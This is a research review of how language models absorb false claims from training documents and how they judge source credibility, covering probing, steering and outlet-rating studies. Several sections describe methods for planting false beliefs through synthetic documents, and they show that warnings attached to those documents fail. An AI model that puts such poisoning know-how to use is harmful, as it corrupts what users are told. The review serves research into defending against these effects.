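Krestnikov's models started with no knowledge, whereas *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) tested how repeated contradictions affect a model that already knows a fact. The researchers continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on documents about 52 well-known facts, such as the capital of France or the fastest animal. Some documents gave the correct answer and the rest gave one plausible false answer, such as Marseille or the tiger. Both answers appeared in the style of encyclopedias, news reports, forums, academic papers and social media, so style did not indicate accuracy.

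When a tenth of the documents were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. This rose to 27 to 33 per cent when half were false, and to more than 55 per cent when nine tenths or more were false. The false answers mostly replaced correct ones. The share of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25 to 35 per cent, even when the evidence was more mixed. Individual answers tended to stay the same for long periods and then flip suddenly.

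A model with prior knowledge is evidently harder to mislead than one without, since the false answer stayed well below half even when the training mixture was evenly split between true and false versions. But the training set contained almost nothing besides these 52 facts, and the false versions all agreed with each other. In ordinary pretraining, a false statement about the capital of France would compete with a vast amount of correct text.

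Churina and colleagues also measured which answer the model favoured at each layer. After training on false documents alone, one model still favoured the correct answer, "cheetah", over the false one, "tiger", for roughly the first 26 of its 36 layers, and switched only near the end. A model that gives the wrong answer might therefore still contain some correct knowledge. But averaged over all the questions, the middle layers did not clearly favour either answer, and on some questions the switch came much earlier.

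### Warnings attached to false documents

None of these models had any indication of which documents were false. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents that were explicitly marked as false. The documents were about claims such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and included Reddit threads about whether Sheeran should have spent £4 million on a training facility. Strongly worded text before and after each document stated that the events never happened and that readers should not take the story as fact.

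The warnings made almost no difference. Before training, the models expressed belief in the claims 2.5 per cent of the time. This rose to 88.6 per cent after training on documents with warnings, and to 92.4 per cent after training on the same documents without them. When Mayne and colleagues instead put the documents and their warnings in the prompt, the rate was only 15.3 per cent, so the models could understand the warnings there.

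The same failure occurs with behaviour as well as facts. Mayne and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of bad behaviour labelled as forbidden, and it adopted the behaviour nearly as often as a model trained on the same examples without labels.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had seen the same effect while studying how to give models false beliefs deliberately. For each false claim, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages, and fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. The claims ranged from plausible news to obvious falsehoods, such as a law of gravity in which the force falls with the cube of the distance. Adding a sentence at the top of each document, saying it had been inserted to make language models believe something false, reduced belief only in the obvious falsehoods.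 A longer preamble that identified the false parts had the same result. When asked, the model easily recognised that documents with these warnings were untrustworthy.

One instruction did work when Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations instead of documents. They put it in the system prompt, a hidden instruction at the start of a conversation, which listed the false facts and told the model to pretend they were true. Without that prompt, the trained model no longer showed the false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training had changed a part of the model involved in role-play without changing its normal answers. The same instruction at the top of ordinary documents reduced belief but did not reliably prevent it.

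Correcting false claims is different from adding a warning to them. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a model on Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. The model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires. A model trained on corrected versions of the posts did so in 3 of 36, close to the 1 in 36 for a model trained on neutral text.

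### Famous names and unknown ones

Ordinary documents indicate their credibility less directly than a warning does, through the people and institutions they mention. Slocum and colleagues tested whether these mentions affect what a model learns. They had another language model, Claude, rewrite their documents in several ways while keeping the false fact. One version mentioned only real, well-known people and institutions, another used believable invented ones, and a third mentioned none.

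The three versions produced about the same degree of belief. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened belief on some measures, but it also made the documents vaguer, so it is unclear which change was responsible. Belief depended much more on whether the documents were consistent with each other and on how often and how directly they stated the false fact.

The result is evidence against a strong version of the idea that models learn more from sources they already consider credible, but the test was limited. Every document in a training run supported the same claim, so the model never had to choose between a famous institution and an unknown one. Belief, as measured by direct questions, was also close to its maximum, so an effect of credibility would have been hard to detect. And the famous institutions were no more accurate within the training data than the invented ones,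 whereas in the experiments with markers the model had seen how reliable each marker was.

### What counts as believing

These studies measure belief mainly by asking questions. A model may give the false answer to a direct question but not rely on it elsewhere. To test this, Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on repeated false sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then used them in a guessing game with eight city cards. The model answered seven yes/no questions, each about whether the capital was among four of the cities, and a fixed procedure picked the card that best fitted the answers.

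In direct tests, the models favoured the false capital 96 to 100 per cent of the time. In the game, the false capital's share of the choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with models trained on true sentences. Part of the gap arises because the game can correct any single wrong answer. But even on a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the false one in only 42 per cent of games, compared with 27 to 29 per cent for models trained on true sentences. Conversely, some models that passed the direct test still made more wrong choices in the game, and later training on the true facts corrected the models' direct answers but not their choices.

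Slocum and colleagues found deeper belief in their models. One model that had learned to bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F used the wrong temperature when writing code for an oven, and defended it in arguments with another model. The variety of the training documents may explain the difference. When Slocum and colleagues used paraphrases of one text instead of many kinds of document, the models showed about as much belief when asked directly, but the false fact influenced their related reasoning much less. A figure such as 88.6 per cent therefore measures how a model answers direct questions, and the claim's effect on other tasks depends on how the model learned it.

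### Changing the gradient instead of the text

If a model can understand a warning in its prompt but not learn from it in training, the fault may lie in how training turns a document into changes of the weights. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, tried to correct that step directly. Goggles is a set of small networks that operate only during training. For each document they read the model's activations, the gradient and the effect of what the model has already learned from fine-tuning, and calculate a correction *r*. The training procedure then uses

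*g* + *r*

in place of the ordinary gradient *g*. The aim is for the model to learn the content of the document as fiction, even though the document itself carries no warning.

Penman trained Goggles on about 4,000 invented subjects and four of the claims from *Negation Neglect*. For each subject, Penman gave one copy of the model the documents in its prompt, with an explanation that they were fictional, and asked it questions about them. Penman then trained a second copy on the documents through Goggles, without the explanation, and asked it the same questions. Penman adjusted Goggles to bring the second copy's answers closer to the first's, while keeping the model's answers to unrelated questions unchanged. Penman then kept Goggles fixed and applied it to new documents.

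The test model was Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. The table shows how often the model treated the content as false after training. "Dentist" is a claim about an invented dentist in Portland.

| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist | 24 invented novelists | 50 other inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without warnings | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents with warnings | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
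| Documents without warnings, through Goggles | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

The warnings again had no clear benefit, which independently supports the main finding of Mayne and colleagues on a smaller model. Goggles succeeded without lowering the model's scores on two general tests of knowledge and reasoning. A simpler method did about as well on the first two claims. It trains the model simultaneously on the documents and on the answers of a copy that has been told the documents are fictional but, unlike Goggles, it needs new questions and answers for every subject.

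Penman also made a version that described the documents as test material planted by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. After training on this version, the model treated the claims as false at least as often. It mentioned Redwood in 79 per cent of its rejections of the dentist story, but never when answering neutral questions. A model can therefore store a claim's source in its weights and recall it when the claim's truth is in question, at least when trained to do so.

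Someone has to choose which documents to send through Goggles, because it does not detect unreliable ones. Penman tested it on only one model and with only one fine-tuning method, which trains a small set of added weights. Goggles stopped working when the later training used a lower learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) than the one it had been prepared for.

### Why markers worked and warnings failed

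In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, a meaningless string reduced how much a model learned from a document. It is odd that a paragraph stating that a document is false has a smaller effect.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The preference for reliable markers was small, and the model partly absorbed definitions with the unreliable marker too. Krasheninnikov and colleagues attribute this to association by proximity, because the alias and the wrong name appeared next to each other. The words "Sheeran" and "gold medal" also appear next to each other in a document with a warning. The drop in belief from 92.4 to 88.6 per cent is likewise small but in the right direction.

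Heavy repetition could hide a larger effect of the warnings. In the experiments with markers, each alias had a single definition, while Mayne and colleagues used thousands of documents for one claim. If a warning halved what a model learned from each document, ten thousand documents with warnings would teach as much as five thousand without. Slocum and colleagues found that false beliefs typically appeared after two thousand to ten thousand documents, so the final belief rates might hardly differ. Penman's results for novelists are evidence against this explanation, because the warnings had no effect even though each novelist had only six short texts. But those runs used a high learning rate and produced nearly complete belief, so they do not rule it out.

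Fine-tuning alone is a less convincing explanation. It probably makes false beliefs easier to produce, because it concentrates training on one claim without the large amount of other text that would contradict it in pretraining. However, the main experiments with markers used fine-tuning too, and markers also had a weak effect in the tiny model trained from scratch.

Mayne and colleagues propose that training has a bias toward storing claims as true. They found that a model can reach weights that respect the warnings, but that this solution is unstable and further training moves away from it. The loss helps to show why nothing holds the model there. For a document with warning w and content c, the loss is

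−log p(w) − log p(c | w).

The model can reduce the second term by learning to predict the Sheeran story only after a warning, or by learning the story as fact and predicting it everywhere. Both reduce the loss on the training documents equally. If learning the story as fact takes a smaller change to the weights, training will tend to teach the model that. Penman suggests this may also happen because the warning is only a small part of the text and so contributes little to the gradient. Neither problem arises when the negation is part of the claim, as in "Sheeran did not win", because the model then has to learn to predict the word "not".

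Stage one of the marker experiments included questions and answers that contradicted the unreliable definitions. These add a third term to the loss, −log p(a | q), for an answer a to a question q that contains no marker. A model that stored the false definitions as facts would predict these answers badly. Learning that definitions with this marker did not help answer questions therefore lowered the loss, and the model treated new definitions with the marker the same way. The documents about Sheeran had warnings but no questions and answers showing that he had lost.

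This is the best-supported explanation, because several separate results fit it. Without stage one, the markers "is" and "isn't" made a difference on only one of two kinds of test. Goggles works after thousands of examples of how a model should answer once it has learned from a false document. Those examples are a deliberate version of what stage one did by accident. The instruction to pretend also fits, because developers train chat models to follow a system prompt in the conversation where it appears, so the model already had practice in keeping such behaviour separate from its normal answers.

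One remaining difficulty is that a pretrained model has already read many debunked rumours and satirical articles, along with text that contradicts them, which should have taught it to link warnings to errors, as in stage one. The link may be too weak, because real warnings vary in wording and often appear far from the evidence that supports them. Or the model may have learned the link, but thousands of documents about a single claim outweigh it. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by first training a model on many false documents with warnings, each accompanied by questions with the true answers, and then on a few new documents with warnings but no questions. If belief in the new claims fell sharply, the weak link was the problem. If the effect then faded as the number of documents grew, repetition was also part of the problem.

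## Traces of source credibility inside the model

The training experiments measured models' answers. A model might also have an internal estimate of a source's credibility that doesn't show in its answers, and researchers have looked for such an estimate in models' activations. Credibility means how believable a source seems, which can differ from how reliable it is.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the stronger studies also change the activations. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the name of a newspaper, copies the activations at one layer from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer changes to match. In steering, the researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the activations. Both methods can show that something in the activations affects the output,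 but not what it represents. For example, a direction that makes the model rate the *New York Times* more highly could represent accuracy, fame or a sober tone.

### Grouping truthful authors

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early theory linking how a model represents truth to who wrote its training text. In this theory, truthful authors share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model could group these authors into a "truthful persona", infer from the context whether the current text belongs to that group, and continue it accordingly.

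Joshi and colleagues first tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They used a probe to predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful from its activations after the question, before it had begun to answer. The probe's accuracy reached about 70 per cent. But Alpaca answered only about 39 per cent of the questions truthfully, so always predicting an untruthful answer would be right about 61 per cent of the time. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the probe was detecting the style of the question or a false assumption in it. A probe that only recognised trick questions could be just as accurate.

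Fine-tuning had a larger effect. After training on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions, Alpaca answered 74 per cent of the others truthfully, although the topics were unrelated. Training on ordinary trivia did not help. However, "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so Alpaca may partly have learned to contradict the question. On a second set of misconceptions, the same training raised the share of truthful answers only from 54 to 59 per cent, an increase within the margin of error.

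The most informative test used four invented arithmetic operators, each with a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. Joshi and colleagues trained a small network on equations from seven agents, each equation beginning with the name of the agent who wrote it. Three agents used all four operators. The other four used only three, and the network then had to predict those agents' answers with the fourth. When two of the first three agents were nearly always right and the third was nearly always wrong, the network gave true answers for an agent who had been truthful on the other operators and false answers for one who had not.

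In a second version, each of the first three agents was truthful on only two of the four operators. The network gave false answers for the most truthful of the new agents, because the known agent most like it was wrong about the fourth operator. The network was predicting each source's answers from those of similar sources, which tracks reliability only if sources that are accurate on one subject tend to be accurate on others.

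Probes also recovered both the true and the false answer from the network's last layer, whichever agent it was imitating, so the network seems to have computed both and then output one. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found a similar separation in Llama 3.3. The model played historical characters such as Darwin, and truth probes scored falsehoods the character would have believed, for instance that light travels through an invisible ether. The scores are scaled so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

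After fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, the model took on the character's identity in 98 per cent of tests, but the scores of these falsehoods rose by only 0.05. More intensive character training raised them by 0.12. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general, caused the largest shift, raising the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. Imitating a source therefore mostly changes what the model writes, and only slightly changes what it represents as true. This counts against a strong version of the 2023 theory, in which the persona determines what the model treats as true.

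*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds on this theory with the hypothesis that probes aimed at a model's current persona will transfer better to new situations. But a persona is a type of author, and none of these experiments tested whether the model represents how reliable a particular real source is.

### Eight news outlets

*Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) looked for such opinions in vision-language models, which process images as well as text. The study showed the models screenshots of the same six news articles under the names of eight outlets and asked whether each outlet was a credible, trustworthy news source. An outlet's score is the log-odds of the model answering "yes" rather than "no", so a score of zero means that both answers are equally likely. The table compares the scores from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with ratings of factual reporting by the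 website Media Bias/Fact Check, where a lower rating is better.

| Outlet | Model's score | Media Bias/Fact Check |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | +6.3 | 1.4 |
| Reuters | +5.8 | 0.0 |
| *Guardian* | +4.4 | 1.8 |
| BBC | +3.9 | 2.1 |
| *Daily Mail* | +1.5 | 7.1 |
| *Daily Mirror* | +1.1 | 6.0 |
| *The Sun* | −0.7 | 5.0 |
| *National Enquirer* | −4.6 | 8.0 |

The rank correlation between the two columns, with the ratings reversed so that higher is better, is 0.88, but with only eight outlets, the confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00. Most of the agreement comes from the division between the top four outlets and the bottom four. Giving every outlet in a group the same score would still produce a correlation of 0.87. Among the three British tabloids, the model's order is the reverse of the website's, and the model scores the *Daily Mail* as credible despite its poor rating. The model's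 order also depends on the question. When Liao and Cao asked about trust instead of credibility, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.48 with the original one.

To find where the network computes its credibility ratings, Liao and Cao first trained a probe to separate the top four outlets from the bottom four. The probe separated them perfectly at every layer, even the first, where the network has hardly processed the name. But the same kind of probe could learn arbitrary labels for the outlets with 64 per cent accuracy, so the first probe was probably memorizing names. They then trained a probe to predict the model's numerical score for an outlet left out of the probe's training. On this harder test, the probe did best at layer 19 of 28, where it explained 79 per cent of the variation in scores.

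Patching pointed to the same region. Liao and Cao copied activations from a *Daily Mail* screenshot into the run for a *National Enquirer* screenshot, and measured how much of the difference in score came with them:

transfer = (patched score − *Enquirer* score) / (*Mail* score − *Enquirer* score).

The transfer was 3 per cent at layer 17, 37 per cent at layer 19 and 85 per cent at layer 21. InternVL3-8B, a model from another family, showed a similar rise at about the same relative depth. The patch covered only the last position in the prompt, where the model forms its answer. The result shows at which layer the opinion reaches that position, but the network may have recognised the outlet at an earlier layer, elsewhere in the prompt.

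The steering experiment used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. One feature was active for the *New York Times*, Reuters and the BBC, and another for the *Enquirer*, *The Sun* and the *Mirror*. Adding the second feature to the activations for the *New York Times* lowered its score from 6.3 to 2.6. Adding the first feature to the activations for the *Enquirer* raised its score from −4.8 to −3.2. Both scores moved in the expected direction, but neither changed sign.

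Liao and Cao also varied the evidence in the articles. One version cited named people and public records, while the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational language. The top four outlets still scored +1.6 on average with the weak version, and the bottom four scored −1.0 with the strong one. Adding the negative feature for the top outlets lowered their score on weak articles to −0.8. This steering was about 61 per cent as strong on outlets not used to choose the feature, such as NPR and Al Jazeera. Telling the model to ignore the outlet and judge the evidence had a larger effect than steering.

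Liao and Cao conclude that the model gives more weight to the outlet's name than to the evidence. But they asked the model to rate the source, and one weak article is little reason to stop considering Reuters credible. Their interventions are good evidence that the activations contain an assessment of the outlet that affects how the model rates it, but do not show that this assessment affects which of the outlet's claims the model accepts.

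### Sound methods and impossible statistics

Many sources have no reputation for a model to recall, so it must judge them by what they write. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. They varied how one source, an analyst, supported their figure. In different versions, the analyst gave only the figure, described an unsuitable method in technical language, or described a suitable method with no statistics, valid statistics, or impossible statistics. One impossible statistic was a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points for a survey of 2,400 customers, when the real margin would be about 1.7.

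The researchers measured the analyst's influence as

(model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's figure − average of the others).

If the others average 82 per cent, the analyst says 49 and the model answers 60, the analyst's influence is 0.67. When nobody else in the chat supported the analyst, the analyst's influence on Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. Across all six models, adding impossible statistics to a suitable method raised the analyst's influence about 74 per cent as much as adding valid ones did. Unsuitable methods gave the analyst hardly more influence than offering no support.

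The models could recognise some of these errors. When asked to review the analyst's claim on its own, they identified the impossible margin of error at least 95 per cent of the time. Five of the six models usually identified an impossibly high correlation in a public health claim. But none identified the error in a marketing claim more than 23 per cent of the time, so part of the pooled result comes from an error the models rarely notice in any setting.

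The results are less stark on the customer question, where the models detect the error best. The table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, averaged over chats with different amounts of support for the analyst.

| Model | Suitable method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
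| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |

These models gave the impossible statistics almost no credit but did not penalise the analyst for them, though a careful reader would trust someone less after seeing an impossible figure. Doubts about the figure appeared in 29 per cent of Sonnet's written reasoning on this question, and in about half of those cases Sonnet still endorsed the analyst.

Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist of statistical errors to look for. They report that the checklist produced blanket scepticism, with models that trusted impossible statistics less also trusting valid ones less. Yet their figures suggest that some models were partly selective. The checklist cut the analyst's influence on GPT-5.4 from 0.48 to 0.26 when the statistics were impossible, but only from 0.58 to 0.54 when they were valid.

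To see what the models represented, Pradhan and Goley trained probes on the activations of two open models reading the chat. They trained each probe on one of the three subjects and tested it on another to check whether the signal was general. A score of 0.5 is chance.

| What the probe had to distinguish | Qwen3 32B | OLMo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable from unsuitable methods | 0.83 | 0.92 |
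| Valid from impossible statistics | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The signal for methods was not just a response to long or technical text, because it remained when the researchers removed the parts of the activations that tracked prompt length or the density of technical terms, and the descriptions shared few words across subjects. Pradhan and Goley caution that the signal may track whether a method suits the task. That would be more useful than a signal for prose style, but a source can describe a suitable method and still invent the results.

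They also tested whether the analyst's wording affects the estimate. They added random noise to the model's input for those words, then restored the original activations one layer at a time. Restoring them in the lower layers recovered much of the original estimate, and the pattern was almost the same for valid and impossible statistics.

Some information about validity was present. Within the customer question alone, a probe on OLMo distinguished valid from impossible statistics almost perfectly, even in the full chat. But when the models read the claims on their own, a probe trained on the public health claims separated the customer claims perfectly but called the valid ones impossible and the impossible ones valid. The models seem to represent particular errors without a general signal that something is wrong, so an overseer might need a separate probe for each kind of error.

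### Steering between memory and the prompt

A model can also face a knowledge conflict between a document in the prompt and what it learned in training. For Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, a typical case is a prompt that states that the capital of France is Lyon and then asks for the capital. They recorded the activations *h* at the end of many such prompts and at the end of the same questions without the false passage. They then subtracted one average from the other to obtain a direction:

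*v* = average *h* (question alone) − average *h* (passage and question).

Adding a multiple of *v* to the activations at one layer made four models rely more on memory, and subtracting it made them rely more on the passage. On one set of questions, Gemma-2-9B's share of remembered answers rose from 33 to 81 per cent, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 34 to 57. Directions computed from randomly divided prompts had almost no effect. The direction computed from this set also worked on most of the other sets, though on one it raised the share of remembered answers only from 36 to 39 per cent.

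The direction does not distinguish good passages from bad ones, so it does not seem to be where a model decides whom to believe. On a test that supplied deliberately false documents and gave credit for following them, steering towards the prompt raised Llama's score from 62 to 82 per cent. Lou and colleagues also computed directions from passages that agreed with the right answer and from irrelevant passages, and these pointed almost the same way as *v*. On one set of questions, steering with *v* raised the share of remembered answers from 16 to 87 per cent, and steering with the direction from irrelevant passages raised it to 74 per cent.

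The direction therefore mainly controls how much the model relies on its prompt. A model with source discernment could adjust this reliance itself, depending on where the passage comes from. Researchers could test this by changing only the name of the source and measuring how far the activations move along *v*. Lou and colleagues did not vary the source this way.

### Reliability, or something that goes with it

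Fame does not explain news outlets' ratings. InfoWars and Breitbart are well known, but they scored −11.1 and −9.2 in a further test by Liao and Cao, far below the *National Enquirer*. Adding the name of Bob Woodward, a famous journalist, to an article also barely changed its score.

Style is harder to rule out as an explanation. The articles were identical, but the top four outlets always had a broadsheet layout and the bottom four a tabloid one. When the page didn't name an outlet, the two layouts differed by only about one point, compared with nearly six between the groups of outlets. But the model could still associate an outlet's name with its usual writing style.

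Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, found a connection between style and credentials. They added a one-line hint to exam questions, stating which answer a person with a given qualification preferred. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54 per cent of one set of medical questions correctly without the hint, 92 per cent when a certified physician endorsed the right answer, and 19 per cent when the physician endorsed a wrong one. They also computed a direction from the difference between correct answers written like a professor and like a high-school student, with no mention of either. Subtracting this direction made models less susceptible to misleading hints from named experts. An expert's title and an expert's prose therefore seem to have related effects inside the model, which makes it harder to measure reliability separately from style.

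Subject matter also affects how models rate a source's credibility. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, people and models rated empty, spiritual-sounding statements attributed to a scientist or a spiritual leader. People found the scientist more credible, but the models rated the spiritual leader higher in ten of twelve combinations of model and question format. When the researchers rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, keeping them just as empty, the models' ratings shifted back towards the scientist. The models were rating how well the speaker matched the wording. A probe trained on such ratings could measure that match instead of the speaker's reliability.

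The hardest alternative explanation to exclude is reputation, meaning what other people write about a source. Newspapers, encyclopedias and rating websites all discuss the *National Enquirer*, so a model could learn that the tabloid has a poor reputation without ever comparing its claims with the facts. A close match with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings would not rule this out, because those ratings or others like them may have been in the model's training data. *Do You Trust Me?* (2026) has a similar limitation, because it finds signals of trustworthiness in models' activations using labels that record how trustworthy people found a narrative, not whether it was accurate. Reputation may be enough for judging newspapers, but it would not help an overseer judge a new AI system whose mistakes nobody has written about.

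Two recent methods could help separate these explanations. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses probes to look for information about a text's authorship and compares them with simple classifiers that use only words, groups of letters, or statistics such as sentence length. If such a classifier does as well as the probe, researchers need not assume that the model represents anything deeper. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses the usual procedure by reconstructing the activations from known properties of the input. Researchers could use this method to test whether a source's accuracy helps explain the activations after accounting for fame, style and the other properties.

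A decisive experiment would use invented outlets, because real ones differ in too many ways at once. A researcher could create 64 and vary five properties independently:

- whether 95 or 60 per cent of the outlet's claims are true
- whether it publishes often or rarely
- whether its style is formal or casual
- whether it covers science or sport
- whether other documents praise or criticise it

There are 32 combinations, with two outlets for each. The researcher would train a model on the outlets' documents, then record its activations while it reads the same neutral sentence under each outlet's name. A probe trained to predict accuracy from one outlet in each pair should then work on the other. The most important cases are the 16 accurate outlets that other documents criticise and the 16 inaccurate ones that they praise. If the model has learned only reputation, the probe should fail to distinguish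 accurate outlets from inaccurate ones with the same reputation.

Even if a probe succeeds, an intervention would still be needed to test whether the model uses its estimate of reliability. Researchers could give the model a new claim from an inaccurate outlet and patch in activations from an accurate outlet that matches it in the other four properties. If the model uses the estimate, it should become more likely to accept the claim. The same patch should have little effect on a passage with no named source. If it has a similar effect there, it may only have increased the model's reliance on its prompt, as Lou and colleagues' direction does.

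## How models rate real outlets and weigh them in a conflict

Researchers can also study a model's judgments of source reliability without access to its activations. They can ask the model to rate real outlets, or give it a claim from a source and measure how much its answer changes. The second method tests whether the model acts on the ratings it reports.

### Ratings of thousands of news sites

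Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, asked models to rate news websites from 0 (very low credibility) to 1 (very high). Their 2025 update covers 7,523 sites and nine models, which are OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Each prompt gave only the site's web address, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. It could answer −1 if it had no information about the site.

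The reference scores came from *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023), which combined several sets of expert ratings. One set is from NewsGuard, which scores sites from 0 to 100 against nine standards of credibility and transparency. The standards include correcting errors and disclosing ownership, so the scores are only a rough guide to the share of a site's claims that are true.

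The models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.50 with the experts' scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. All nine models fell between 0.45 and 0.55. Their ratings correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.79 on average. If the experts' scores were accurate and the models erred independently, two models that each correlate 0.50 with those scores would correlate only about 0.25 with each other.

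If we applied the three-source calculation to two of the models and the experts, we would estimate that each model correlates 0.89 with the truth and the experts only 0.56, which would suggest that the models are the better judges. More likely, the models share errors because they learned similar opinions from similar text, though the correlations alone cannot prove it.

Larger models more often declined to rate a site, especially a little-visited one, while smaller models tended to guess. Yang and Menczer checked the answers for 200 sites by hand and found that five of the nine models confused aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation, with aldf.org, the Animal Legal Defense Fund. When a model gave a rating, however, the site's popularity had no clear effect on how well it matched the experts' ratings.

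### False alarms and political skew

A simpler test is to ask models to label each outlet "reliable" or "unreliable". In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the text of 2,286 news homepages, of which NewsGuard rated 1,188 reliable and 1,098 unreliable. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick.

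The models recognised between 85 and 97 per cent of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini rated 32 per cent of these as unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35 per cent. Both also rejected about three quarters of the outlets to which Media Bias/Fact Check gives medium credibility.

This many false alarms would be a serious problem where most outlets are reliable. Suppose a model checks 1,000 outlets, 100 of which are unreliable. If it correctly flags 95 of those and wrongly flags 35 per cent of the other 900, then 315 of its 410 warnings, or 77 per cent, will be wrong.

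The homepages added little to the models' accuracy. Loru and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, a score that penalises both misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Gemini scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 with only the web address, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. Most of the information the models used was therefore already in their weights or in the site's name.

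Loru and colleagues also asked each model for keywords that explained its verdict. Words such as "trump", "biden" and "deep state" recurred for unreliable outlets, and two models often gave "local news" as a reason to consider an outlet reliable. Keywords that summarised the homepages overlapped much more between reliable and unreliable outlets, so the two groups seem to cover similar topics. But a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

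When Loru and colleagues compared equal numbers of outlets from the left, centre and right, the models also wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than other reliable outlets. The researchers suggest that extremist language and misinformation often appear together in training text, so models also rate legitimate journalism that uses similar terms as unreliable. Using 2,683 sites with a known political audience in the United States, Yang and Menczer likewise found a liberal bias in all their models. Telling a model that it was a Democrat or a Republican shifted its ratings in favour of outlets on that side. A site's accuracy does not depend on who rates it, so these ratings partly measure something other than accuracy.

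Newer models can have similar blind spots. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, asked four models to judge from the text alone whether articles were real or fake. GPT-5.2 wrongly labeled real entertainment stories fake more often than real hard news, by 8.8 percentage points, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so by 10.1 points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference. Rewriting celebrity stories in the style of hard news had small and inconsistent effects, so style does not seem to be the main cause.

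### Invented sources and repeated claims

When sources conflict, a model has to choose between them, which rating them does not require. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied such choices with invented sources, to avoid the political and other associations of real ones. They tested 13 open models: four sizes of Qwen2.5 and three each of OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3.

Each prompt contained two tables about a fictional person, building or event that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The model had to choose between the two answers, A and B. Without any named sources, it had no good reason to favour either. The researchers then attributed each table to a government agency, a newspaper, a private person or a social media user, and measured the source preference,

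P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named).

A model might give answer A a probability of 50 per cent without sources. If that rises to 60 per cent when a newspaper supports A and a private person supports B, the model's preference for the newspaper is 10 percentage points. The researchers averaged this difference over 7,440 pairs of tables. They showed each pair in both orders because models often favour a table for its position.

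Every model preferred a claim with any source to one without. The models ranked the four types of source in similar ways. In the combined ranking, government agencies came first and newspapers second, with private people and social media users below them. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All the models tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

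Repetition could reverse the ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one government agency against social media users and changed how the users' version appeared in the prompt:

| How the social media version appeared | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table attributed to two users | 6.2 points |

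All 13 models switched from the government agency's version to the social media version when the social media table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user. When one table named both users, the models still preferred the agency's version. A truth discovery method that detects copies would instead count the second user even in a shared table and ignore a second copy from the same user. In the bridge example, forty copies of one forum post could therefore mislead a model through its prompt as well as its training.

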